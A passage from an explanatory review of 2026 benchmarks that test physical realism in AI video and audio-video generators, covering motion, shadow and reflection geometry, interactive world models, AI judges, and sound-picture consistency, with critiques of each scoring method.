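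The rotational inertia test, one of the eight, can hardly distinguish correct motion from incorrect motion. A thin-walled hollow cylinder should take about 15 percent longer than a solid one to roll down the ramp, but a generator that showed them arriving together would score 0.93, almost exactly what the real recordings score. A good result on this test therefore shows little more than that the cylinders rolled down at similar speeds.

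The results for contact are more reliable because three studies with different scenes, different scoring and mostly different generators all point to problems where one object has to act on another. Momentum was the weakest phenomenon in Principia. On the Last Exam's head-on collision, the physical measurements averaged 5 out of 100. PhyGround's raters gave their lowest marks to solid bodies.

### Small differences between models

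Gao and colleagues tested their software on 480 animations that follow the laws of physics exactly, 12 for each task. With the AI model's check switched off, the animations averaged 97.53 out of 100, so the software rarely penalizes correct motion, at least in simple animations where objects are easy to track. The test did not measure whether the software catches incorrect motion, and the tolerance for the connected vessels suggests that it will sometimes miss it.

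The researchers also compared the software's judgments with people's. Ten raters scored 320 of the generated clips, eight from each task, on a five-point scale. The researchers then checked whether the software ranked pairs of clips from the same task in the same order as a person had, treating a tie as a separate answer.

| Who agreed with the human rater | 917 pairs of separately rated clips | 160 pairs judged side by side |
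|---|---|---|
| Measuring software | 51.58% | 53.12% |
| AI judge (Qwen3.6-27B) | 43.40% | 45.62% |
| Another person | 56.60% | 58.54% |

In the side-by-side comparisons, the software and the AI judge were each compared with the majority of several raters, and the last row gives the average agreement between two raters. The software did better than the AI judge and came within about five percentage points of the agreement between two raters. Part of that gap is unavoidable because people using five grades often give two clips the same grade, while a program that calculates scores to several decimal places seldom does. Human agreement is lower here than the 73 percent in PhyGround partly because PhyGround left out ties.

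Even so, people disagreed on how to rank two clips more than 40 percent of the time, and the software disagreed with them nearly half the time. One clip scoring higher than another is therefore weak evidence that its physics is better. Averages over many clips are more reliable, as PhyGround's split-half test shows for human raters, but they can still depend on a few clips.

Most of Seedance 2.5's lead over MiniMax H3 comes from one AI model's ratings of four clips. Seedance leads by 2.87 points averaged over 40 tasks, and 2.39 of those points come from a single task, in which a floating piece of ice melts and the water level should stay the same. Seedance scored 95.61 on it and MiniMax scored 0, because the AI model that screens the clips gave all four of MiniMax's a rating of zero. Without that task, Seedance would still lead by about half a point.

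Rankings of close competitors also change with the method. Wan 2.2 beat HunyuanVideo 1.5 by almost 6 points on the original Physics-IQ, lost to it by about 1 on the corrected version and beat it by almost 4 on the Last Exam. Wan 2.2 tied with Veo 3.1 in PhyGround and led it by 0.04 in Principia. A lead of two or three points on one of these benchmarks does not show that one model handles motion better than another. But the 39-point gap between Seedance 2.5 and CogVideoX 1.5 is too large for any single task or screening decision to explain.

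## Light, reflections and background detail

Lighting errors are visible in a single frame, so a tester can look for them without tracking an object or guessing the playback speed. Analysts developed the main tests of shadows, perspective and mirrors to expose doctored photographs. Researchers later applied them to generated images, and benchmarks published in 2026 also test lighting in generated video.

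### How a shadow test works

Lines drawn from shadow points through the matching points on objects must all meet at the image of the light. Suppose a tester measures the positions of three posts in a frame, in pixels from the top left corner. The first post's shadow ends at (200, 600), and its top is at (300, 400). For the second post, the two points are (800, 600) and (700, 400). The lines through these pairs cross at (500, 0), so the light must be there. The third post's shadow ends at (560, 660), and the line from there to the light passes through (540, 440). If the top of that post is at (520, 440) instead, its line misses the light by 60 pixels. A 5-pixel error in marking the top would move the line by only 15 pixels at the light's height, so it would not explain the gap.

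In many pictures nobody can say exactly which point on an object cast which point of a shadow. Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013), in *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, therefore replaced the lines with regions. The analyst marks a point in a shadow and draws a wedge from it, wide enough to contain every part of the object that could have cast it. The light must lie somewhere in that wedge. The dark side of an object that blocks its own light gives a looser constraint, which only places the light on one side of a line. Each edge of a region is an inequality,

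n · (x − p) ≥ 0,

where x is the unknown position of the light in the image, p is a point on the edge and n is an arrow pointing to the permitted side. A standard technique called linear programming finds out whether any x satisfies all the inequalities at once. If the light is behind the camera, every region flips to the opposite side, so the software solves the problem both ways. When neither version has a solution, it searches for a small group of constraints that contradict each other, which points the analyst to the suspicious objects.

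In simulations by Kee and colleagues, a randomly placed light satisfied a single constraint 73 percent of the time, all of five constraints 10 percent of the time and all of twenty constraints 1 percent of the time. With 10 constraints, the two light directions in a composite picture had to differ by 100 degrees for the method to catch 80 percent of composites. With 50 constraints, a difference of 10 degrees was enough. The method rejected no authentic scenes in these simulations.

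The test missed a fake that the researchers made on purpose. They moved the shadow of a robot figure along the light's rays. This distorted the shadow, but lines drawn from points on the shadow through the matching points on the figure still led to the light. A generated clip can therefore pass the test with a shadow of the wrong shape. The test also assumes one dominant light source.

### Vanishing points and mirrors

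Parallel edges share a vanishing point, but three or more lines that someone has marked by hand rarely cross at exactly one spot. Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, uses the point v that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the lines,

E(v) = Σ (nᵢ · (v − pᵢ))²,

where pᵢ is a point on line i and nᵢ is a unit arrow perpendicular to it. If the lines miss v by a few pixels, the marking was probably imprecise. A large miss suggests that the scene is physically impossible.

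The test also covers edges that are not parallel. The lines between floor tiles run in two directions, each with its own vanishing point, and the straight line through those two points is the floor's vanishing line. Any straight edge on the floor, or on a surface parallel to it such as a countertop, must have its vanishing point on that line, whichever way the edge runs.

Reflections in a flat mirror follow a similar rule, which O'Brien and Farid turned into a forensic test in *Exposing Photo Manipulation With Inconsistent Reflections*. The line from an object to its reflection is perpendicular to the mirror, so all such lines are parallel and must meet at one vanishing point in the image. The test needs several points that are visible both directly and in the mirror.

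### How earlier image generators failed

In 2022 Farid applied all three tests to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time. He generated 25 photos of "a kitchen with a tiled floor". In every one, the tile edges met at a vanishing point to within a few pixels, but the edges of the countertop did not fit the floor's vanishing line. He also generated 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny sidewalk. Most of the shadows looked convincing, but none of the pictures had shadows consistent with a single sun. DALL·E 2 did worst with mirrors. Of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection, 22 had a reflection that plainly did not belong to the scene, and two of the better ones failed the geometric test.

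Farid described the kitchens and shadows as locally consistent but globally inconsistent. Imitation would likely produce this pattern, because each cube and its shadow resemble thousands of photographs, but the shadows of different cubes match only if the sun has a single position. Because larger generators kept producing more realistic images, he thought correct perspective might be just a matter of time.

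A month later, Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, measured shading instead of shadows. Spheres make this easy because a pixel's position within the circle gives the direction the surface faces there. He fitted nine numbers to each sphere to describe the ambient light, the main direction of the light and its finer variation. Fifty generated spheres and 50 photographed ones had similar typical lighting, with an R² of 0.80 (1 would be perfect agreement). He then compared pairs of spheres within ten generated garden scenes, using five spheres from each. Spheres in the same garden should have nearly the same lighting, but R² was only 0.54 for overall brightness, 0.69 for direction and 0.65 for finer variation.

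The drop from 0.80 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 0.80 figure compares medians of 50 images, which reduces the effect of measurement errors, while the others compare individual spheres. Farid did not run the paired test on real photographs, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers to distinguish generated images from photographs without seeing the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight line segments in the picture, and the third only a map of its perspective. The classifiers could tell the two apart, which shows that the geometry of generated images differed from that of photographs overall. This doesn't prove that any given image had impossible geometry, because a classifier can also use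 harmless differences, such as certain camera angles being more common in generated images.

In his 2025 TED talk, Farid still said such errors occur because AI doesn't model the geometry of the world, according to PetaPixel. But he tested only one picture, of captured soldiers.

### Optics in the video models of 2026

The Last Exam (Gao et al., October 2026) has five tasks on optics. Its scoring combines an AI model's visibility check with physical measurements.

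| Task | Main quantity the software compares | Error that earns half marks | Best of eight models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rod with four marks slides down a wall | Spacing of the marks, corrected for perspective | 10% variation | 88.34 (HunyuanVideo 1.5) | 66.77 |
| A laser beam enters water | How far the beam bends | 0.12 in a ratio that should be 1.333 | 66.18 (VBVR) | 44.55 |
| A laser beam hits a mirror | Angles of the incoming and outgoing beams | 90 degrees | 96.15 (Seedance 2.5) | 33.73 |
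| A lamp lights four upright rods | Whether lines along the shadows meet at one point | 5% of the frame's diagonal | 69.64 (VBVR) | 35.71 |
| Four beams strike a water surface at different angles | Whether all beams imply the same refractive index | 5% spread | 39.66 (HunyuanVideo 1.5) | 19.28 |

The mirror scores are the most extreme and the least informative. Seedance 2.5 and VBVR scored about 96, while Cosmos 3 Super, Wan 2.2 and CogVideoX 1.5 scored 0. The tolerance is so loose that a beam leaving the mirror 30 degrees off course still earns 75 percent of the marks for angle, and VBVR's physical score of 95.4 is compatible with an error of about 9 degrees in every clip. The other three scored 0 because the AI model that screens the clips rejected all of theirs, so the zeros do not measure angles. In several of the failed examples, the reflected beam was missing.

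The rod task is closest to the forensic shadow test. On a level floor, the shadows of upright rods point away from the spot beneath the lamp, so lines drawn along the shadows should meet there. In a Seedance frame of 1270 by 726 pixels, lines that miss their meeting point by 73 pixels get half marks. No model scored above 70, so even the best models make shadow errors large enough to measure with a ruler.

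The last task is the most demanding because all four beams depend on the water's refractive index. Some bend as they cross the surface, and others hit it at such a shallow angle that they reflect completely. HunyuanVideo scored highest on this task, while Seedance, the overall leader, scored 9.09. Yet HunyuanVideo earned no physical marks on the simpler task of a single beam entering water. A model that had learned how water bends light should do well on both tasks, though a zero can also mean that the software could not find the beam.

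VBVR is a small test of the optimists' prediction that channels improve together. It is built on Wan 2.2, so the differences between the two should come mostly from its further training. VBVR averages 67.7 on the five optics tasks, against 34.6 for Wan 2.2. On the other 35 tasks it averages 33.5, about two points below Wan 2.2. On the bouncing ball task, Wan 2.2 scores 85.66 and VBVR scores 0, and VBVR's physical score is the one the software gives a ball that does not rebound repeatedly. VBVR's optics improved without its mechanics improving, but the prediction was about larger models and more data, and VBVR is the same size as Wan 2.2.

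### Shadows and reflections on a walk

Interactive worlds are harder for a generator because the user decides where the camera goes. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 such systems with fixed sequences of keyboard commands. Its physics tests are 60-second walks, of which 26 examine reflections and 8 examine shadows. An AI judge, Qwen3-VL-PLUS, rates how plausible the reflections are from frame to frame, or whether the expected shadows are present and match the lighting in direction and shape. Mechanics tests check, for example, whether the camera passes through walls, and memory tests check whether a place is still the same when the user returns.

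| System (first-person view) | Light | Mechanics | Scene memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra 2.0 (NVIDIA) | 69.1 | 4.8 | 66.5 |
| Happy Oyster (Alibaba) | 67.5 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Genie 3 (Google DeepMind) | 60.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| HY-World 1.5 (Tencent) | 48.8 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| minWM (ShengShu) | 4.4 | 0.0 | 41.4 |

Lyra 2.0 scored highest on light but almost always failed on mechanics. As with VBVR, competence in one channel is a poor predictor of competence in another. The 34 cases cover both first-person and third-person views, and a single case can move a score by three points or more, so small differences within the light column are not meaningful. Xu and colleagues also excluded walks in which the camera did not respond to commands, so each system's score is based on a somewhat different set of walks.

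### Whether AI models can see lighting errors

Those light scores are only as reliable as the AI judge. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether vision models detect broken physics or only traces of the editing that broke it. The researchers used graphics software to render 500 scenes, each with one correct image and ten faulty ones. The errors included missing reflections, shadows pointing the wrong way and objects floating above the floor. The researchers then trained three open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, to name the error.

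The important test used the same kind of error but changed how the researchers produced it. For example, they can make a shadow point the wrong way by moving the lamp or by pasting in a shadow from another rendering. A model that understands shadows should recognize the error either way. The score for LLaVA-1.5, one of the models, is averaged over all 11 labels and penalizes both misses and false alarms.

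| Test images | Naming the error | Telling faulty from correct |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes, same method | 64.0 | 94.8 |
| New shapes, materials and lighting | 52.4 | 86.7 |
| Same errors made by a different method | 40.8 | 77.9 |
| People, on new scenes with the same method | 82.0 | 96.0 |

LLaVA lost 23 points when the editing method changed, so traces of the editing accounted for much of its success. It still did far better than guessing, and Esfahani and colleagues call the answer to their title question "mixed". They did not report how well people do when the method changes, so part of the drop may be because the new images are harder for everyone.

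Shadow errors were among the hardest to identify. In a pilot run, LLaVA-1.5 recognized 99 percent of floating objects but correctly labeled only 12 percent of shadows that pointed the wrong way. It never identified cases where an object's shading and shadow implied different lights, mistaking them for shadows that pointed the wrong way. LLaVA-1.5 is much older and smaller than the judges in current benchmarks, so these numbers do not carry over to WorldRoamBench. But they show that a judge's accuracy on one source of errors is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and every new generator is a new source. Measuring lines in the image instead of relying on a judge avoids this problem.

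### The argument from incidental detail

Background details that the prompt doesn't mention might be some of the best evidence of whether a generator simulates a scene. The argument is that developers concentrate on what people notice. Captions and prompts name the main subject, and people who rate clips mostly watch the person or the ball in the middle. Developers therefore have little reason to fix an error in the lettering on a parked van, so it should remain after the main event looks right. A generator that simulated the scene would not neglect the background in this way, because the same state would determine both the van and the ball.

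Diffusion training scores every patch of the video, including wallpaper, which is why LeCun considers it wasteful. Background textures therefore get plenty of training, but the relation between the background and everything else gets little weight, because a shadow that points ten degrees off changes few pixels.

The kitchens that DALL·E 2 generated loosely fit the argument. The prompt mentioned the tiled floor, which had correct perspective, but not the countertop, whose perspective was inconsistent with the floor's. But the worst failure was the dinosaur's reflection, which Farid's prompt had explicitly requested. He suggested that reflections were "presumably" poor because they are less common in training images. If so, rarity matters more than whether the prompt mentions a detail, and testers should look for unusual scenes rather than unmentioned details.

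Improvements in lettering also count against the argument. Garbled shop signs, a typical background error in 2022, have mostly disappeared. Falling objects get far more attention, yet scores on the Last Exam's physical measurements of free fall averaged only 13.9 out of 100. The comparison is not quite fair, because spelling requires getting a pattern right, which both a simulator and an imitator can do.

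Objects that change while out of view provide better evidence. Xu and colleagues had each system simulate a walk away from a place and back, then reconstructed the scene in three dimensions from the frames of each half. They compared the two reconstructions in both directions to detect things that had disappeared or been added, like the extra castle tower in Genie 4. A gap between the reconstructions counts as an error only if it exceeds the spacing of the points within one reconstruction. The average score fell from 65.4 on walks of up to 15 seconds to 41.3 on walks of 30 to 60 seconds, while scores for obeying the user's commands fell only from 82.6 to 79.6.

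The systems kept doing what the user asked while the surroundings drifted, as the argument predicts. A simpler explanation is that these systems can use only a limited stretch of earlier video, which no longer includes a place once the user has been away long enough. That would happen however much attention the place received in training. The measure also compares only shapes, so a sign would pass if its wording changed but its size didn't.

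Repeated textures offer a check that needs no reconstruction. For four points on a straight line, at image positions t₁ to t₄, the cross-ratio is

(t₃ − t₁)(t₄ − t₂) / ((t₃ − t₂)(t₄ − t₁)).

Perspective changes the distances between the points but not their cross-ratio, which is why Gao and colleagues use it for the sliding rod. For four evenly spaced points, such as the edges of equal floor tiles, the cross-ratio is always 4/3. If the edges lie 10, 12, 14 and 16 metres from a camera that is 1.5 metres above the floor and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, they appear 150, 125, 107.1 and 93.8 pixels below the horizon, which gives a cross-ratio of 1.33. If the generator draws the third edge 5 pixels too low, the cross-ratio becomes 1.64. A tester could run this check on any tiled floor, brick wall or row of windows in the background of a clip.

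Mirrors and shiny objects also show things the prompt left out, such as the part of the room behind the camera. Nobody can check that part in an ordinary clip, but in an interactive world the user can look in a mirror, turn around and see whether the room matches. This would combine the reflection and memory tests, which WorldRoamBench scores separately.

Neither WorldRoamBench nor the Last Exam directly tests the argument from incidental detail. In the Last Exam's optics tasks, the laser or the shadow is the subject of the prompt. A direct test would measure the same relation, such as the shadows of four fence posts, in clips about the fence and in clips about a dog running past it. If the argument is right, the dog clips should contain more errors, and the difference should persist across versions of a model. Without such a comparison, the argument is a plausible guess with mixed indirect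 evidence.

An observation by Xu and colleagues suggests that incidental details can also influence the main event. In the same first-person scene in Genie 3, the camera was less likely to pass through a wall when the view included a held object, such as a cup or a weapon. Stating in the prompt that the viewer was human did not fully remove the difference. The researchers give no counts. A wall is equally solid whether or not the visitor carries a cup, so the effect seems to be learned from video games and other footage in which hands are visible and walls stop the player.

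## Whether the sound fits the picture

None of the benchmarks for motion and lighting covers sound, so a generator could score well on all of them even if its soundtrack belonged to a different event. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether sound and picture fit together. AV-Phys Bench, from May, has people answer yes-or-no questions about each clip. AcoustiTrace, from August, uses software to measure the sound and compare it with what the picture implies.

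### What people heard in 268 scenes

Cui and colleagues built AV-Phys Bench from 268 ordinary prompts, which cover 41 physical principles, and 53 prompts that ask for impossible events. They sorted the ordinary prompts by what changes during the clip. In 127, nothing changes, as when a coin spins with a metallic ring. In 105, an action changes the sound. For example, a mallet moves from the longest bar of a xylophone to the shortest, so the pitch should rise with every stroke. In the other 36, the surroundings change, as when someone goes underwater mid-sentence.

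Seven joint audio-video models each made one clip per prompt, usually eight seconds long. The researchers scored the clips on five dimensions. The two content dimensions are whether the picture shows what the prompt describes and whether the soundtrack contains the sounds it describes. The three physics dimensions are whether the picture obeys physical laws, whether the sound does, and whether both fit the same event.

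For each prompt, the researchers wrote about nine true-or-false statements. In one prompt, the scene moves indoors through a heavy door, and the sound must become quieter and lose its high frequencies just as the door closes. Three trained raters marked every statement without knowing which model had made the clip, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 75 percent of the statements. A clip passed a dimension only if every statement under that dimension was true, and it passed on physics only if it passed all three physics dimensions.

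| Model | Content, all scenes | Physics, all scenes | Physics, nothing changes | Physics, an action changes the sound | Physics, surroundings change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.903 | 0.660 | 0.732 | 0.552 | 0.722 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 0.806 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.267 | 0.250 |
| Veo 3.1 (fast version) | 0.795 | 0.216 | 0.315 | 0.124 | 0.139 |
| LTX-2.3 | 0.403 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.111 |
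| Ovi 1.1 | 0.209 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.000 |
| MagiHuman | 0.086 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| JavisDiT++ | 0.138 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Every model did worse on physics than on content. Veo 3.1 got the content right in four out of five clips and the physics right in about one out of five. Cui and colleagues tested a fast version of Veo, which may not be Google's best. In one Veo clip, a large dog and a small dog each barked in time with their mouths, but both had the deep bark of a large dog. Kling 3.0 Omni showed someone going under water while talking, but the voice stayed almost fully intelligible. In a Seedance 2.0 clip, the mallet moved correctly along the xylophone, but the tune went up and down.

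The strict pass rule exaggerates the differences between models. Seedance's clips met 84 percent of their physics statements on average and Veo's met 55 percent, a much smaller gap than the threefold one in the table. But of the 477 clips by Seedance, Kling and Veo that failed on physics, only 28 percent broke a single statement, and 43 percent broke three or more. The order of the top four models did not change when the researchers repeatedly resampled the 268 prompts.

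Scenes where an action changes the sound were harder than steady scenes for every model that passed more than a handful of prompts. Changing the surroundings lowered the pass rates of Kling and Veo but made almost no difference to Seedance. That result is based on only 36 prompts. Seedance passed 26 of them, so its true pass rate could be from about 56 to 84 percent.

Picture and sound can also agree on something impossible. Seedance passed the cross-modal dimension on 75 percent of its clips but all three physics dimensions on only 66 percent. So in 9 percent of its clips, sound and picture matched but at least one of them broke a physical law. The same was true of 21 percent of clips from both Kling and Veo. A tester who checked only for agreement would have passed these clips, just as they would have passed the imaginary ball that bounced higher each time with thuds to match.

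These prompts, like PhyGround's, usually state the expected outcome. The one about the alarm clock in the foam-lined box, for instance, states that the ringing becomes quieter and muffled. Cui and colleagues removed the outcome from 195 prompts and had Seedance generate the clips again. Its physics score fell from 0.626 to 0.595 and its cross-modal score rose from 0.692 to 0.728, but neither change was statistically significant. Seedance therefore seems to produce most of the expected sounds even when the prompt doesn't describe them. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with weaker models, which may depend more on the wording.

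### An AI judge with measuring tools

Rating more than 2,000 clips by hand is slow, so the team also built an automatic evaluator. It combines Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with ten programs that analyze the soundtrack, such as by finding when sounds start, tracking pitch and loudness, comparing the sound before and after an event, and estimating the reverberation time (RT60). Gemini first describes the clip and chooses which programs to run. It then uses its description and the measurements to mark each statement as true or false.

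The sound tools raised Gemini's agreement with the raters' majority from 71.6% to 78.7%, averaged over the five dimensions. The largest gain was on whether the sound obeys physics, from 61.6% to 76.8%. Tools for extracting and enlarging video frames helped less, and adding them to the sound tools lowered agreement to 74.0%. The researchers suggest that Gemini already processes the picture well, and that a single enlarged frame can skew its verdict on the whole clip.

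These figures look better than they are because most clips failed. Averaged over the seven models, raters failed 70 percent of the clips on the cross-modal dimension, so a judge that marked every clip as a failure would have agreed with them 0.70 of the time. Gemini alone agreed slightly less often, at 0.685, and Gemini with the sound tools somewhat more often, at 0.768.

| Share of clips that passed on physics | People | Gemini alone | Gemini with sound tools |
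|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.660 | 0.567 | 0.201 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 0.343 | 0.485 | 0.201 |
| Veo 3.1 (fast version) | 0.216 | 0.444 | 0.164 |
| LTX-2.3 | 0.097 | 0.257 | 0.060 |

The tools made the judge stricter. This brought its verdicts closer to people's on the weaker models but moved them much further away on the best one, and it erased Seedance's lead over Kling. Cui and colleagues report a correlation of 0.934 between the evaluator's pass rates and people's, but that covers all seven models and all five dimensions, and the weak models are easy to tell from the strong ones. A judge that rejects most correct clips will become less useful as generators improve and produce more correct clips.

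### Eight measured relations

*AcoustiTrace* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the yes-or-no questions with direct measurement. Its eight tests follow a sound from the impact that makes it, through the room, to the listener. The software takes the expected value from the generated picture, not the prompt. If a prompt asks for a car driving away and the clip shows a parked car, the software marks the clip unusable for that test instead of counting a physics error.

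The team wrote 605 prompts for generating video from text and 748 for generating it from a starting image, and tested nine models. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the models, for generation from text unless marked otherwise.

| What should hold | Seedance 2.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.7 | LTX-2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger of two visible actions is louder | 83.98 | 75.10 | 82.37 | 88.51 |
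| An impact sound rises as fast as in a real recording (from an image) | 50.15 | 73.28 | 73.70 | 62.56 |
| An impact sound dies away smoothly | 91.39 | 98.61 | 85.91 | 90.00 |
| A sound does not start before its visible cause | 99.16 | 98.62 | 95.68 | 86.52 |
| The echo fits the visible room | 24.28 | 73.51 | 33.20 | 41.08 |
| A source moving away gets quieter at the right rate | 86.48 | 71.85 | 74.49 | 81.63 |
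| A source coming closer gets louder | 71.32 | 88.68 | 71.69 | 74.11 |
| A source at constant distance keeps its loudness | 76.57 | 81.79 | 82.03 | 92.18 |

Li and colleagues warn that the same score can represent different amounts of error in different rows. The first row is the simplest, because the software only checks which of two sounds is louder. Random loudness would score 50. Two open models, JavisDiT++ and Ovi, scored 51.52 and 56.44, so the loudness of their sounds depended little on how hard the visible blow was.

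To check the scores, the researchers deliberately damaged the sound of real recordings, and every score fell as the damage grew. They also showed 30 experts pairs of generated clips, and the software gave the higher score to the clip the experts preferred about 90 percent of the time. But there were only eight pairs for each of the eight relations, which is too few to show how well the software scores unusual clips.

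### How far timing is solved

The near-perfect scores for cause and effect are the best evidence that leading generators have learned when a sound should start. Weaker models have not learned this. Given a starting image, the open models Ovi and UniVerse-1 scored 50.60 and 44.97.

However, the test catches only sounds that come too early. The software matches a sound to an event that happened up to 0.7 seconds earlier, so a hammer blow whose bang comes half a second late can still get full marks. It counts a sound as early if the sound comes more than one millisecond before the visible contact, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that the software cannot locate events that precisely. If its timing errors were random, it would flag about half of all perfectly synchronized sounds. Scores near 100 therefore suggest that the detected sound regularly comes a little after the detected contact,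 either because the models produce sound late or because the software's timing is biased.

The models look worse on DeSync, a measure of how far sound and picture are out of step. *T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated it with a program called Synchformer and found averages of 0.68 seconds for Veo 3.1, 0.79 for Kling 2.6, 0.81 for Sora 2 and 0.88 for Wan 2.6. Viewers would easily notice an error that large in a single hammer blow.

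The prompts explain part of the difference. Those in T2AV-Compass are long and describe several events, often with speech or music, while AcoustiTrace uses clips with one or two clear impacts. *AVC-Reward* (Wu, Pan et al., 2026) points out that Synchformer estimates a single offset from the whole soundtrack. Background music and narration need not match any movement, so they can distort the result.

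In *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?*, Sharma and Tapadiya (2026) tested four common synchronization measures by shifting the sound of real clips by known amounts. They calculated how consistently each score worsened as the shift grew, from 0 (no response) to 1 (perfect). Synchformer reached 0.84, and the other three scored between 0.16 and 0.39. Synchformer is good at ranking short, clean clips by how far out of sync they are, but this does not show that its estimates in seconds are right for a busy scene.

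In these results, the best models place the sound of an isolated impact at or shortly after the contact. It is still unclear how well they keep several overlapping sounds synchronized with the picture.

### The first milliseconds of an impact

A stick hitting a metal locker makes a sound that reaches full strength almost at once, while the sound of a stick hitting a cushion builds more slowly. Li and colleagues tested this on 143 real recordings of a drumstick striking objects. Each model received the first frame of the recording as its starting image and generated the blow. The software then measured the attack time, which is how long the sound takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its peak, and compared it with the attack time in the real recording. The score is

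s = 100 × exp(−|ln(T_g / T_r)| / 0.35),

where T_g is the generated attack time and T_r the real one. A sound that takes twice as long to rise as the real one scores 14.

Seven of the eight models that accept a starting image did worse on this test than on the test of whether the sound dies away smoothly. Li and colleagues conclude that generators have learned that an impact makes a sound but not how quickly the sound should rise. This conclusion needs caution because the scoring is so strict. The software measures loudness in steps of 5.8 milliseconds, and most of the real impacts that the researchers used to check it rose in about two steps. If a real sound rises in two steps and a generated one in three, the score drops to 31, even though most listeners would probably not notice the 6-millisecond difference.

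If Seedance's score of 50 came from the same error in every clip, its attack times would be wrong by a factor of about 1.27. An error of that size would get full marks in the echo test. Generators may still be weak at impact onset, but these scores do not show that they handle it worse than loudness or decay.

### Estimating a room's echo from its picture

The echo test has the lowest scores and depends most on the software. Its prompts usually show a room from a fixed camera while somebody claps once and stays still. The software must estimate the reverberation time once from the sound and once from the picture.

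The sound is easier to analyze than the picture. A program isolates the clap, keeps only the frequencies around 500 hertz, corrects for background noise and measures how fast the remaining energy falls. The clap rarely stays audible through a full 60-decibel drop, so the program estimates the rest of the drop from the slope it has measured.

The software estimates the distance to each point in the picture and divides the picture into surfaces. It identifies each surface's material, such as carpet or brick, and finds the closest match in a table of measured sound absorption from PTB, Germany's national metrology institute. An AI model uses the picture, the distances and the absorption values to estimate the room's volume and total absorption. The Sabine formula converts these into a reverberation time, which the model then adjusts for whatever the picture does not show.

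Li and colleagues collected 82,828 views of scanned buildings, simulated sound in each one to calculate the reverberation time, and trained the model on 57,977 of these views. On views it had not seen, its average error was 0.064 seconds. But those views came from the same 83 scanned scenes as the training data, so this is weak evidence of its accuracy in unfamiliar buildings. A more useful check used 26 recordings of people clapping in real rooms, where the estimates from the picture and from the sound typically differed by a factor of 1.21, and never by more than 1.75.

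A clip scores 100 if the two estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of each other and 0 if they differ by a factor of 3 or more. In a room with a reverberation time of 0.8 seconds, a clap that dies away in 0.53 to 1.2 seconds scores 100, one that takes 1.6 seconds scores 58, and one that takes 2.4 seconds scores 0. If every Seedance clip had the same error, its average score of 24.28 would mean the echo was wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.8 for Veo. Both errors are larger than any in the check on real rooms.

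The software could not score many clips because it needs one clear sound followed by enough quiet to measure the decay. It cannot use a clip if the clapping continues, background noise covers the echo, or the clip ends too soon. Of the 84 clips that each model generated from text, it could use 41 of Seedance's, 49 of Veo's and 34 of Ovi's. This is partly a limit of the method, since it also rejected 18 of 44 real recordings of clapping. *V2SA-Bench* (2026), published in November, is a benchmark for systems that add spatial sound to video. It avoids part of the problem by testing only speech, for which reliable estimators exist, and by distinguishing only between rooms that should sound dry and rooms that should sound highly reverberant.

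The picture also contains limited information about the echo. *MMAudioReverbs* (2026) describes a system that estimates a room's acoustics from a recording, with or without a picture. Adding the picture improved its estimates of the first reflections but hardly improved those of the later decay, which reverberation time measures. The system in *Enabling Immersive Audio-Visual Experience from Any Video* (2026) computes a room's acoustics from video alone, and its errors were also mostly in the later decay. A small mismatch between echo and room therefore doesn't prove that the sound is wrong, so AcoustiTrace is right to allow a wide margin.

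That margin also means that a generator that gave every room a reverberation time of 0.4 seconds would get full marks whenever the software estimated between 0.27 and 0.6 seconds from the picture. In the simulated views, the median was 0.375 seconds. This may be why JavisDiT++, which failed the physics questions of AV-Phys Bench on every clip, scored 69.81 on echo, nearly three times Seedance's score. A simple control would be to score each clap against the room from a different clip. If the score hardly changed, the model would not be adapting its echo to the room. Li and colleagues do not report such a control.

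### Whether training explains the pattern

Li and colleagues suggest that generators are good at what their developers reward. Most development aims to make the sound start at the right moment and match the meaning of the picture, such as a bark for a dog. ImageBind, the usual measure of the match in meaning, compares the overall content of sound and picture and is insensitive to details such as how fast a sound rises. The researchers also cite the shortage of training clips that combine a clearly audible echo with reliable information about the room.

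Developers still use these measures. *GenAV-1.5M* (2026), a training collection released in November, evaluates models with ImageBind and DeSync. But training methods have begun to go further. AVC-Reward and *SyncReward* (2026), which appeared in October as training signals for generators, also penalize sounds that suggest the wrong material.

What Google and Alibaba rewarded in training does not explain why a single model's echo score depends so much on the kind of input. Wan 2.7 scored 33.20 when it worked from text and 76.28 when it worked from an image, while Veo 3.1 scored 73.51 from text and 46.17 from an image. The two sets of clips may show different kinds of room, and with about 50 usable clips in each, a few unusual rooms can shift an average by several points, but not by 30 or 40.

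Sharma and Tapadiya's results raise another doubt, because ImageBind scored only 0.16 when they tested whether it responds to shifts in time. Rewarding a model for a high ImageBind score would so teach it little about timing. Models could have learned timing without such a reward, because the bang comes with the contact in almost any recording of hammering. But the echo varies with walls and furniture that the camera may not show, and a film's soundtrack may have been recorded elsewhere. Li and colleagues' second reason, the lack of suitable examples, therefore seems stronger than the first. It also fits the sceptics' account, in which generators learn what recordings show often and clearly.

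No experiment has separated the two reasons. A developer could do so by training one copy of a model on clips with clear echoes in known rooms, and another on the usual clips with an added reward for producing the right echo.

### Newer models

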